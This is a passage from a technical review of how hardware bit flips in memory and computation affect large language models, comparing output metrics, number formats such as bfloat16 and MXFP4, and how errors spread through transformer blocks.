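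This calculation assumes that a fault which ruins one answer also ruins most others. Sun and colleagues did not measure damage across successive requests, because they restored the flipped bits after each run. Other results make the assumption plausible. Liu and Chen calculated perplexity over many passages of text, so a collapse in their trials is unlikely to reflect a single passage. Wang and colleagues tested each of their chosen flips on 1,140 questions. For 25 of the 64 bits chosen by one method, Llama-2-7B with that bit flipped began its answer with the same token on at least 90% of the questions.

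How much this matters in practice depends on how often real hardware produces such faults and whether the memory reports them. An operator can limit the damage by watching for repeated tokens and reloading the model when they appear. This would catch many distorted answers but miss a faulty weight that occasionally changes a plus sign to a minus in otherwise fluent text.

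## How the choice of output metric changes the verdict

The same model can look robust or fragile depending on what researchers count. Sun and colleagues report both a small average loss and a high rate of meaningless text from the same set of experiments. The average covers every task, model and fault type, while the rate counts one kind of failure in the worst setting, memory faults on GSM8K.

### The criteria side by side

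| Criterion | What researchers compare | Used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any changed token or word | Faulty output with fault-free output | Chai and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | Counts harmless synonyms as failures |
| Wrong final answer | Final answer with the answer key | Sun and colleagues | Includes mistakes the model makes without faults |
| Task accuracy | Share of correct answers with and without faults | Huang and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Lets gains cancel losses |
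| Overlap score | Words or characters shared with a human-written text | Sun and colleagues; Chai and colleagues | Gives a high score to a reversed meaning |
| Sentence similarity | Vectors that represent the meaning of two outputs | Agarwal and colleagues | Barely registers one wrong number |
| Perplexity | Probabilities the model gives to a fixed text | Chai and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Does not test the model's own writing |
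| Share of collapses | Number of ruined outputs with number of runs | Sun and colleagues; Liu and Chen | Ignores fluent mistakes |

Sun and colleagues score translations with BLEU and chrF++, which count the word and character sequences that an output shares with a human translation. They score summaries with ROUGE. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts shared words and is usually calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the output's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "The bridge opened in May", the faulty output "The bridge closed in May" scores 0.80 because four of its five words match. The output "In May traffic first crossed the bridge" keeps the meaning but scores only 0.67.

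Agarwal and colleagues used both exact word matching and cosine similarity, which handles paraphrases better. Software turns each output into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Two long answers that differ in a single number usually score close to 1, even if the question asked for that number. Sun and colleagues object that neither measure may fully capture whether an answer is right.

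To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a fixed text of N tokens and record the probability pᵢ that it assigns to each one. The perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). It reflects changes in these probabilities that are too small to alter any output. In the earlier "Celsius" example, researchers comparing outputs would class the fault as masked, but the fault would slightly raise the perplexity of a text containing that sentence.

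### Why corruption rates from different papers don't compare

If a fault has no effect on a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) is 0% by Chai and colleagues' definition. By Sun and colleagues' definition it is 20%, because the model gets a fifth of the questions wrong even without the fault. Normalised performance corrects for this on average, so it is the safer figure to quote from Sun and colleagues' study.

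The rates also come from different sets of runs. Chai and colleagues found 200 SDCs in 3,000 single-fault runs on each of six models. If 200 is the total for all six, the rate is 1.1%, close to the 0.9% from the 2023 study. But about a fifth of the single-fault runs crashed and left no output to compare, so the rate among finished runs would be about 1.4%. The 2023 study deliberately used faults that leave control flow intact, so its rate describes a different population of faults.

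Longer answers also fail a strict comparison of tokens more often, because each extra token is another chance for a change.

Different metrics can give very different results on the same data, as an invented example shows. A researcher injects one fault into each of 1,000 runs, using questions that the model answers correctly without faults. The faults leave 980 outputs unchanged, subtly alter 15 and make 5 meaningless. Of the 15 altered outputs, 9 only reword the answer and 6 reach a wrong result. Those 15 have an average overlap score of 0.9 with the fault-free text, and the 5 meaningless outputs score 0.

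| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with any changed token | (15 + 5) / 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Wrong final answers | (6 + 5) / 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Average loss of overlap | 1 − (980 + 15 × 0.9) / 1,000 | 0.65% |
| Collapses | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |

The highest result is four times the lowest. A second model could match the first two rows exactly, with 20 altered outputs and 11 of them wrong, but have no collapses into meaningless output.

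Average perplexity can make the same faults look far worse. Suppose the perplexity on a fixed text is 8 under 995 of the faults and 10,000 under the five that ruin the output. The mean is about 58, which suggests a badly damaged model, but the median is still 8.

Averages also hide damage in other kinds of generative models. In *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, a single fault reduced overall performance by at most 3.7%, yet 7–28% of faults caused visible artifacts, such as an object inserted into the scene.

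### How multiple-choice tests conceal damage

Sun and colleagues attribute the smaller losses on multiple-choice tasks mainly to how these tasks are scored. The researchers compare the model's scores for the listed options and take the highest as its answer, rather than having the model write one. A fault can therefore lower every option's score, or push an unrelated word above all the options, without changing the answer.

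Measuring damage by the relative loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test can hide severe harm to a model. Wang and colleagues chose flips for their destructive potential, and those in one set of 64 nearly always pushed Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000. Yet 63 of the 64 reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, by less than half. The unaltered model scored 47.1% and random guessing scores 25%, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and was only guessing would show a relative loss of just 47%.

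For 60 of those 64 flips, the model's most likely first token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Accuracy could stay near the guessing level only if the scoring compared the four letters and ignored every other token. A user would have received almost no usable answers.

Wang and colleagues also applied the flips to three vision-language models built on Llama-2-7B and asked them open questions about images. All 64 flips reduced accuracy by at least half. Guessing earns little credit on open questions, which may explain some of the difference, but the models and tasks also changed.

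A model can behave strangely even when its accuracy falls only slightly. With another selection method, at least 14 flips reduced accuracy by less than 10%, although the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions.

How much faults affect TruthfulQA scores depends on the experimental set-up. The scores barely changed in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but when Huang and colleagues injected computation faults as the model produced its first token, the average score fell from 62.78% to 60.35%, a relative loss of 3.9%. The score on ARC, a test of school science, fell by 3.8% under the same faults.

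A low starting score also hides damage. On a two-option test, a fault that switches an answer makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If faults switch a fraction q of answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy falls from a to a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, a loss of q(2a − 1). When q is 10%, a model that starts at 84% loses 6.8 percentage points, while one that starts at 56% loses only 1.2.

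Huang and colleagues had this problem with XCOPA, a two-option reasoning test that includes Haitian Creole and Estonian. Their three models averaged 55.72% accuracy without faults, and the largest average drop was 1.35 points, compared with 4.25 on BoolQ. By the formula above, the XCOPA drop would require about 12% of answers to switch, and the BoolQ drop about 6%. These estimates are rough because the formula leaves out outputs with no valid answer, but they suggest that faults changed a larger share of answers on XCOPA than on BoolQ, even though accuracy fell less.

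In the same study, the weak baseline on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, made it hard to tell the types of fault apart. Computation faults at the first token usually do more harm than memory faults, but here the two left almost identical scores of 43.14% and 43.19%.

### Which tasks suffer most

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, performance fell most on GSM8K, on average. A fault during translation or summarising may lower the quality of the text without ruining it. In GSM8K's arithmetic problems, one wrong step can carry through to the final number, which is scored as either right or wrong.

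Most of the GSM8K loss seems to come from memory faults. The 3.85% average covers two models and three types of fault. If it is a simple mean, the six losses add up to 23.1%, and the two memory-fault losses, 13.09% and 9.36%, make up 22.45 of that 23.1. The four computation-fault losses would then average about 0.16%, which is too small to suggest fragility.

Chai and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of tasks. They injected one to eight faults per run and measured functional probability, the share of all runs that ended in a correct inference. It held up relatively well on GSM8K, where some models were still at about 60% after eight faults. It declined most steeply on WikiText-2, where the model predicts Wikipedia text, and XSum, where it summarises a news article. GPT-2's functional probability on WikiText-2 fell from 68.6% to below 10%. The researchers suggest that language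 modelling and long text generation are more vulnerable than reasoning.

Their experiment only weakly supports that ranking. They tested single examples or passages instead of whole datasets because injecting faults into GPU instructions is so slow, but a model's sensitivity to faults varies between inputs. For tasks scored by accuracy, they also chose examples that the models reliably answered correctly without faults. GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K problems, so any problem it reliably solves is far from typical, and the correct answer probably scores well above the alternatives, which makes it harder for a fault to change.

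The scoring also differed between tasks. A small numerical error can change perplexity without changing a multiple-choice answer, so WikiText-2 will look more fragile if the researchers allow little change in perplexity. Crashes count as failures on every task and became the most common abnormal outcome as the number of faults rose.

The results don't follow task difficulty either. GSM8K was by far the hardest of the four accuracy-scored tasks for the GPT-2 and Llama models, but its decline was comparable to that of the other three.

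### Fluent mistakes and meaningless text

An accuracy score counts a fluent wrong answer and a page of repeated symbols as equally wrong. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, most of the wrong GSM8K answers were fluent, except when Qwen2.5-7B had memory faults and meaningless text became more common. The models would probably have made some of the fluent mistakes even without the faults.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted corrupted answers into four types:

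- Token corruption is meaningless or malformed text.
- Language drift is grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Logical corruption is fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Premature termination means that the model stops before it finishes its reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek's model switch from English to Chinese after some faults. A score based only on the final number would not reflect such a switch if the number were still correct.

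Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in stored weights at bit error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, with ten trials per setting. On AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems), most corrupted answers at the lowest rates were fluent but illogical. Language drift and early stops appeared at intermediate rates, and most corrupted answers at high rates were meaningless text. On LiveCodeBench (programming problems), most corrupted outputs were illogical at rates up to 10⁻⁹, and all were meaningless at higher rates.

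Trials at the lowest bit-flip rates are weak evidence about the effects of faults. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a rate of 10⁻¹² flips an average of 0.11 bits per trial, so about nine trials in ten contain no fault. Small models also get many competition problems wrong without any faults. Unless the researchers excluded those problems, ordinary mistakes could account for much of the logical corruption at these rates.

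The collapse at higher rates is easier to explain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, about 112 of the same model's bits flip, and around seven of those are top exponent bits, so almost every trial would contain at least one enormous weight.

Wen and colleagues attribute the sharper change on programming tasks to the strict rules of code. Strict rules explain why a slightly damaged program fails its tests, but not why the text becomes meaningless. The study also used different models for mathematics and programming, so the task may not be the cause.

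### Reasoning steps, beam search and worked examples

Sun and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of generative tasks to errors that spread from one token to the next. But they also found that two models withstood faults better on GSM8K when writing out their reasoning, even though this makes the output longer. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The first compares generative tasks with multiple-choice tasks, which differ in content and scoring. The second uses the same arithmetic problems and changes only the prompt, which either allows reasoning or restricts the output to the final number.

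A model that must answer immediately cannot correct an error in a later step. With reasoning, normalised accuracy stayed around 1.0 under computation faults and around 0.9 under memory faults, and was lower without reasoning in both cases. Many tokens in a chain of reasoning also have little influence on the result. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K answer and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions and fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that such critical positions hold the numbers used in the calculation.

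Sun and colleagues' comparison slightly favours reasoning, because their computation faults hit only the reasoning tokens, not the final answer. The effect is probably small, because if the reasoning takes 200 tokens and the answer three, a random fault would hit the answer only about 1.5% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't account for the fact that longer answers allow more time for faults, because each trial contains exactly one fault regardless of length. In normal use, if every token takes equal time, generating 203 tokens takes about 68 times as long as generating three, so about 68 times as many computation faults occur. Reasoning lowers the risk per question only if it reduces the damage per fault by more than a factor of about 68. Length matters much less for memory faults, because a weight that was already corrupt affects short and long answers alike.

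Beam search can also recover from a fault. Unlike greedy decoding, it keeps several candidate texts and ranks them by the combined probability of their tokens. Suppose a fault gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token. If the next two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 after the right token, but 0.5 and 0.4 after the wrong one, the combined probabilities are 0.32 and 0.12, so beam search chooses the right text. It could not recover if the fault had pushed the right token's probability close to zero.

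Sun and colleagues tested beam search on translation and summarising with two-bit computation faults. They left out memory faults, which affect every step and would have dominated the results. With six candidates, beam search gave a statistically significant improvement only for the two models fine-tuned for these tasks, ALMA-7B and Llama3.1-Summarizer. Keeping more than two candidates took longer without a significant further gain.

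Worked examples in the prompt also reduced the damage. Huang and colleagues gave Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini between zero and ten solved questions before each ARC question, and injected computation faults as it produced its first token. Accuracy under faults rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten. Without faults, accuracy was 85.20% with ten examples and changed little with fewer, so ten examples roughly halved the loss, from nearly 7 points to 3.4. The examples may work by widening the gap between the right option and the other options. More examples do not always help, because a very long prompt can add irrelevant material or exceed what the model can use effectively.

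## Which bits and number formats do the damage

The damage from a flipped bit depends on both its position and the number format. In language models, most of the serious damage comes from flips of the top exponent bit. Integer formats avoid this fault in the weights themselves, which have no exponents, but their scale factors still contain vulnerable bits, though fewer of them.

### One weight in three formats

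A weight of 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. Float16 stores the exponent −6 as −6 + 15 = 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11001, which is 25, so the exponent rises from −6 to 10 and the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, to about 1,311. Bfloat16 stores the same exponent as −6 + 127 = 121, or 01111001. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, to about 6.8 × 10³⁶.

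An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number q between −128 and 127, with no exponent. Many weights share one scale factor s, and each weight equals s × q. Developers usually choose s so that the largest weight in the group just fits. If that weight is 0.127, then s is 0.001, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as q = 20. The top bit of q counts for −128, so flipping it changes q from 20 to −108 and the weight from 0.02 to −0.108. Flipping one bit of q changes the weight by at most 128 × s, which is about the size of the largest weight in the group.

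| Format | Stored value | Lowest bit flipped | Sign bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.020004 | 0.019989 | −0.020004 | 1,311 |
| bfloat16 | 0.020020 | 0.020142 | −0.020020 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| 8-bit integer, s = 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.021 | −0.108 | No exponent |

Numbers from 1 up to but not including 2 fail differently. Their exponent is 0, which float16 stores as 01111, so flipping the top bit leaves all ones. Standard floating-point formats reserve that pattern for infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result such as 0/0. The number 1 becomes infinity because its mantissa is zero, and every other value in the range becomes NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN in a layer's input makes every output of that layer NaN.

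A single bit flip rarely turns a weight into infinity or NaN. Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bi-LORD* that this cannot happen to a weight with magnitude below 1, because its exponent field contains at least two zeros. Activations can be larger, so the problem mainly concerns computation faults.

### Results by bit position

Azziz and colleagues measured the effect of faults at each bit position in LeNet-5, a small digit recogniser with 61,706 weights and biases. They used float32, a 32-bit format with 8 exponent bits, and injected 600 faults at each position. At least half of the flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit, seriously reduced accuracy. Flips in bit 29 had almost no effect, although they divided the weight by 2⁶⁴, which effectively removed it.

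Language models show the same pattern. In Sun and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, bit 14, the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number, caused the largest share of both distorted and subtly wrong answers. Flips that affected only the mantissa never produced distorted text. For single-bit computation faults in Qwen2.5-7B, bit 14 is the only bit listed in the breakdown of distorted outputs.

The sign bit (bit 15) also appears in the breakdown for two-bit faults, but its importance may be exaggerated because the researchers grouped faults by the highest flipped bit. A fault in both bit 15 and bit 14, for example, counts under bit 15. Subtly wrong answers came from nearly every bit position, probably because they include mistakes the model makes even without a fault.

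Huang and colleagues injected computation faults during prefill and recorded accuracy for each bit position. On BoolQ, Microsoft's Phi scored 62.79% when bit 14 flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when any other bit flipped. The upper figure is almost 9 points above the fault-free score of 84.00%, which the researchers do not explain. Faults are unlikely to have improved the model that much, since most of these flips barely change the affected value. One possible cause is that the researchers tested each position on a different sample of questions.

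The study's main experiment, in which Phi scored 82.71% with the same kind of fault in a random bit, supports the idea that these highs and lows are noise. If all 16 positions were equally likely and bit 14 gave 62.79%, the other 15 averaged 84.04%, almost exactly the fault-free score. Bit 14 therefore accounts for essentially the whole loss on this test.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits at chosen positions in 32-bit GPU registers. Flips in bit 30 silently corrupted the output in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. The rate was below 1% for the low-order bits they tested (0 to 12) and at most 1.15% for the middle ones (16 to 28). In one case they traced, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

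Crashes did not follow this pattern. Flips in bits 0 to 12 still crashed about 17% of runs on average, since even a small error in a memory address can cause a crash. In a separate experiment, Chai and colleagues attributed 11% of silent corruptions to wrong addresses. Storing the weights in a different format would not prevent these address errors.

The study's low rates for the lower half of the register may also be misleading, because it skipped bit 14. It tested every fourth bit up to 28, then bits 30 and 31. A GPU register can hold two 16-bit numbers side by side, and the study's code listings include operations on such halves. In a register packed this way, bit 14 is the top exponent bit of the lower number.

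### Why bfloat16 is the most fragile

When Sun and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in three floating-point formats, float16 withstood faults best and bfloat16 worst, with float32 in between. Huang and colleagues report the same order, and report that quantised integers are more resilient than all three. Earlier, *MPGemmFI* (2023) tested five machine-learning models and found bfloat16 more vulnerable than float16 or TF32, a 19-bit format for Nvidia GPUs.

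Number formats differ in how much damage a bit flip can do mainly because they have different numbers of exponent bits. With E exponent bits, flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary value by 2 to the power 2^(E−1), which is 2¹⁶ for float16's five bits and 2¹²⁸ for bfloat16's eight. Almost every weight can jump upward this way because network weights cluster around zero, as *UniCASE* (2026) also reports.

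The smaller jump does much less damage after normalisation. Suppose the faulty weight, originally 0.02, multiplies an input of 1, and the result enters a residual stream whose other 4,095 entries are each about 1. In float16, the error is 1,311, which raises the root mean square from 1 to about 20, so normalisation shrinks the other entries to about a twentieth of their usual size. The damage is serious, but later layers still receive some information about the token.

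In bfloat16, the error is 6.8 × 10³⁶, and its square exceeds float32's limit of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the software calculates the root mean square in float32, the divisor becomes infinite and every entry becomes zero, so the next layer receives no information about the token.

Float32 also has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one causes as large a jump as in bfloat16. But that bit is one in 32 instead of one in 16, so a random fault hits it half as often. This advantage applies only to experiments that inject a fixed number of faults. If faults occur at a constant rate per bit, float32 weights get twice as many because they take up twice as much memory. These ruinous flips would then be equally common in both formats, since each weight has one top exponent bit. Float16 keeps its advantage because flipping its top exponent bit causes a smaller jump.

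### Quantised weights

Sun and colleagues injected two-bit memory faults into 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B made with GPTQ, a method for converting trained weights to low-precision integers with little loss of accuracy. Both versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy, while the bfloat16 original lost more. But all four tests were multiple-choice, the type of test most likely to miss damage. The comparison did not include GSM8K, on which the bfloat16 model had lost 13.09%.

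*BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a method for locating corrupted weights, argues the opposite, that quantisation amplifies faults because each flip causes a larger change when there are fewer bits per weight. Its experiments used only an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, so they do not test this claim against other formats.

The worked example does not support the claim either. Flipping one of the eight bits in the integer version of 0.02 changes the weight by 0.032 on average. In bfloat16, flipping one of the 15 bits other than the top exponent bit changes it by about the same amount, 0.034 on average. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it far more.

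Huang and colleagues tried using integers only where they expected the most benefit. They ran Phi's down projections, which are especially sensitive to faults, in 8-bit integers and left the rest of the model in float16. For each down projection, the software converted the inputs and weights to integers, multiplied them, and converted the results back to float16. The researchers then injected computation faults as the model produced its first token.

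| Test | Format of down projections | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% |
| ARC | 8-bit integer | 84.39% | 83.01% |
| BoolQ | float16 | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| BoolQ | 8-bit integer | 82.93% | 81.74% |

On ARC, the change raises accuracy by 1.25 points when a fault occurs and lowers it by 0.81 points when none does, so it improves average accuracy only if faults affect more than 39% of answers. On BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. Real faults are far rarer, so the modified model would do worse on average in normal use. Huang and colleagues suggest that better quantisation methods, such as GPTQ, could reduce this loss of accuracy.

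### How safe integer weights are

Integer models can still collapse at high error rates, as they did in Liu and Chen's trials. Each of their trials on Qwen2.5-7B flipped 15.7 million of about 52 billion bits, while each GPTQ trial flipped two bits, so the results do not contradict each other.

Applying the method used earlier for OPT-125M to Qwen2.5-7B's collapse rate of 3.4% gives an estimate of about 115 bits, or one in 450 million, that can each ruin the model alone. Like the earlier estimate, this one is probably too high. By contrast, about one in eight two-bit faults distorted the bfloat16 model's answers on GSM8K. This gap is far too large to be explained by differences between the tests.

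Another experiment suggests that integer models are less robust. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports flipping up to 64 random bits in four 8-bit language models. Accuracy fell to chance level in up to 12.5% of runs, depending on the model. Less than 0.04% of the stored bits were in a higher-precision format, so at most about 2.5% of runs should have flipped one of them. Most of the failures in the worst model therefore probably came from flips in the 8-bit weights, and such failures were far more common than Liu and Chen's results would predict. The two studies define failure differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

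Flips in the few higher-precision values do much more damage. When the researchers flipped random bits only in those values, each of the four models fell to chance accuracy within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. If the flips acted independently, at least 2.6% of single flips would be enough to reduce a model to chance accuracy.

Scale factors are often among these higher-precision values. Liu and Chen's models had one float32 scale for each row of weights that produces an output value, but the experiment did not inject faults into the scales. Flipping a scale's top exponent bit would multiply every weight in its row by 2¹²⁸. Flipping that bit in a single bfloat16 weight would have a similar effect, since either fault makes the row's output value enormous.

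A row of 4,096 weights has 4,096 of these dangerous bits in bfloat16 but only one in the integer format, in the row's scale. A 7-billion-parameter integer model with rows of that length would still have about 1.7 million, compared with the estimated 115 ruinous weight bits in Qwen2.5-7B. The scales may therefore be the model's main weakness. They take up only about 0.1% of its memory, so extra error protection for them would need little space.

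*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives a similar ranking in a theoretical comparison, with plain integers highly resilient, integers with a scale factor moderately resilient and floating-point numbers the least resilient.

How far one error spreads depends on the quantisation method. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) examined single bit flips in the matrix that produces queries in Llama 3 8B. A flip changed one weight without quantisation and 70 weights with AWQ, a widely used quantisation method. With one scheme that reconstructs weights from a stored random seed, it changed 99.99% of the matrix. These counts do not measure the size of the changes.

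### 8-bit and 4-bit floating point

Newer low-precision formats use exponents again. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. It stores 0.02 as about 0.0195, and flipping the top exponent bit multiplies that by 256, giving 5. As *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) explains, E4M3 uses the all-ones exponent for ordinary numbers and reserves only one mantissa pattern for NaN. Of the eight E4M3 values that are at least 1 and less than 2, only 1.875 becomes NaN when the top exponent bit flips.

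The 4-bit format described in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) has eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Flipping a value's top exponent bit can turn 1 into 4 or 1.5 into 6, but no flip can produce a magnitude above 6. Because this range is narrow, small blocks of weights share a scale factor, and the most dangerous bits are in that factor.

MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 weights an 8-bit scale made up only of exponent bits. If the largest weight in a block is 0.127, the scale is 2⁻⁵, and a weight of 0.02 is rounded to 0.5 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.0156. Flipping the scale's top bit multiplies every weight in the block by 2¹²⁸, which turns that 0.0156 into 5.3 × 10³⁶. A 4-bit model can therefore have the same extreme error as a bfloat16 one. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) similarly warns that on chips that use shared exponents, one flipped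 exponent bit distorts a whole block.

Nvidia's NVFP4 gives each block of 16 weights an E4M3 scale. Flipping that scale's top exponent bit normally multiplies or divides the block by 256, a much smaller error. NVFP4 also has one float32 scale per matrix. Flipping the top exponent bit of the float32 scale from 0 to 1 would multiply every weight in the matrix by 2¹²⁸, but each matrix has only one such bit.

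According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 uses 4.5, including the block scales. The table shows how often a random flip would hit the most dangerous bit in each format. The table leaves out NVFP4's matrix-wide scale.

| Format | Location of the top exponent bit | Share of stored bits | Size of the jump | Weights affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | Each weight | 1 in 16 | 2¹⁶ | 1 |
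| bfloat16 | Each weight | 1 in 16 | 2¹²⁸ | 1 |
| float32 | Each weight | 1 in 32 | 2¹²⁸ | 1 |
| 8-bit integer, rows of 4,096 | Row scale | 1 in 32,800 | 2¹²⁸ | 4,096 |
| MXFP4 | Block scale | 1 in 136 | 2¹²⁸ | 32 |
| NVFP4 | Block scale | 1 in 72 | 2⁸ | 16 |

At the same fault rate per bit, the 2¹²⁸ jump would occur 1/32 as often in an MXFP4 model as in a bfloat16 model with the same number of weights. This estimate is based only on the arithmetic of the formats, because neither Sun and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report results for FP8 or these 4-bit formats.

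## Where and when a fault strikes

The same bit flip can ruin an answer or have no effect, depending on which value it changes and what the model is doing at that moment. Researchers have compared blocks, matrices and stages of generation to find where faults do the most harm. Their results on stages mostly agree once the definitions are clear, but those on blocks conflict.

### How an error spreads

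During prefill, a layer's input is a table with one row per token and one column per vector entry. If xₜⱼ is entry j for token t, an error δ in the weight Wᵢⱼ shifts output i by δxₜⱼ for every token, which corrupts column i of the output table. If the next layer has the matrix V and nothing in between alters the error, output k of that layer shifts by Vₖᵢδxₜⱼ for every token and every k, which corrupts its whole output table.

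An error δ in a single activation, output i for token t, shifts each output k of the next layer by Vₖᵢδ, but only for that token. The other rows of the table are still correct.

Suppose a faulty weight multiplies inputs of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for three tokens. A weight error of 100 shifts their outputs by 50, −20 and 10. If a computation fault instead adds 100 to the second token's output, the other two tokens' outputs don't change. If two of the next layer's weights for that value are 0.02 and −0.03, the corresponding outputs for the second token shift by 2 and −3.

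Sun and colleagues traced both patterns in a real model by flipping a top exponent bit in the matrix that widens the vector in block 10. The weight fault corrupted one column and then the entire output of the next layer. The computation fault corrupted one row, but the next normalisation step masked the error.

Attention can carry an error from one token to others. The blend for token s is Σₜ aₛₜvₜ, where vₜ is the value vector of token t and aₛₜ is the share of its attention that token s gives to token t. If an entry of vₜ is wrong by 10,000 and a later token gives token t 5% of its attention, the same entry in the later token's blend is wrong by 500. The error cannot reach earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

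### What normalisation does to a large error

If a fault changes one entry from 1 to 10,000 in a vector of 4,096 ones, the root mean square rises from 1 to √((4,095 + 10,000²)/4,096), or about 156. Normalisation divides every entry by this number, so the faulty entry becomes 64 and the others become 0.0064. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, leaving out the learned factors applied after the division.

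| Faulty entry before | Faulty entry after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.000064 |

The faulty entry cannot exceed √4,096 = 64, however large the error, unless the calculation overflows. The next matrix therefore produces outputs of roughly normal size. If its weights have a typical size w, the faulty entry contributes 64w to each output, while the other 4,095 entries together contribute about 0.4w, so almost all of the layer's information about the token is lost.

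The division also applies only to the copy of the vector that enters the next part of the block, so the residual stream still holds the 10,000. Later blocks add outputs of ordinary size to it, so each normalisation step again shrinks the other values almost to zero, unless a block happens to add a large correction. This explains how normalisation can mask a moderate error, as in Sun and colleagues' trace, but not an extreme one. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *FT2*, a study of low-overhead protection against computation faults, that residual connections cannot mask extreme values.

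### Early and late blocks

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of depth by injecting computation faults at the first token, changing only the block and keeping the matrix, position and bit the same. Phi's accuracy on ARC was between 81.26% and 82.21% for faults in the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% for faults in the last three. Accuracy was also lowest for the DeepSeek and Gemma models when faults were in their last three or four blocks.

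Chance is an unlikely explanation. If depth made no difference, the three lowest of the 32 scores would fall in the last three blocks about once in 4,960 tries. But the effect of depth is small. Phi scored 85.20% without faults, and a fault lowered the score by 3 to 4 points in an early block and by about 5 points in the last three.

Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller harm from early faults to self-correction, meaning that later blocks repair some of the damage, whereas few or no blocks remain to repair a fault near the end. The structure of the residual stream makes this plausible. If later blocks don't respond to an error of 100 that enters the stream at block 3, it is still 100 at the end, just like one that enters at block 30. For an early error to do less harm than a late one of the same size, later blocks must offset some of it. But the pattern could also arise because flipping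 the same bit produces a larger error in a larger activation, so the errors would grow with depth if activations do.

Chai and colleagues found a different pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first block (layer 0) had an error rate close to 0.3, and the rates in middle and deep blocks were much lower. GPT2-large had peaks at layers 0 to 2, 13, 21, 23 and 27. Most layers of the two Qwen3 models had error rates below 0.05, with isolated peaks at layer 18 in one and layer 24 in the other.

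The type of fault does not obviously explain the conflict. Both groups corrupted values during computation, although Chai and colleagues' faults could also hit memory addresses. Chai and colleagues also used a stricter criterion and divided by the number of runs in which the block's own output had changed. These differences could raise the rates in every block, but they do not clearly explain a peak in the first.

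Timing may better explain the difference between the two studies. Huang and colleagues injected faults while the model processed the last prompt token, whose output determines the answer. Chai and colleagues sampled instructions from the whole run, including the processing of the earlier prompt tokens. When the model processes those earlier tokens, an error in the first block can spread through attention in every later block. An error in the feed-forward part of the last block doesn't affect the generated text, because the model never uses that output. Compared with other blocks, the last block should therefore be less vulnerable while the model processes the earlier prompt tokens and more vulnerable when it processes the last one.

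Small samples could explain many of the scattered peaks. Chai and colleagues ran 5,000 trials per model, or about 179 per block in Llama 3.2 3B if spread evenly. At the earlier estimate of 1.1% silent corruptions per run, that would yield about two corrupted outputs per block. Even if the 200 corruptions behind that estimate came from each model rather than all six, there would be only 12 per block. A rate of 0.3 might therefore represent three corrupted outputs out of ten, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%.

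Galil and colleagues also found early layers especially sensitive, but they deliberately flipped the signs of large weights, mainly in vision models. The first filters of an image classifier detect edges, and all later layers depend on them. Language models have no such filters, so the result is weak evidence of how sensitive their first blocks are to random faults.

### Which matrices matter most

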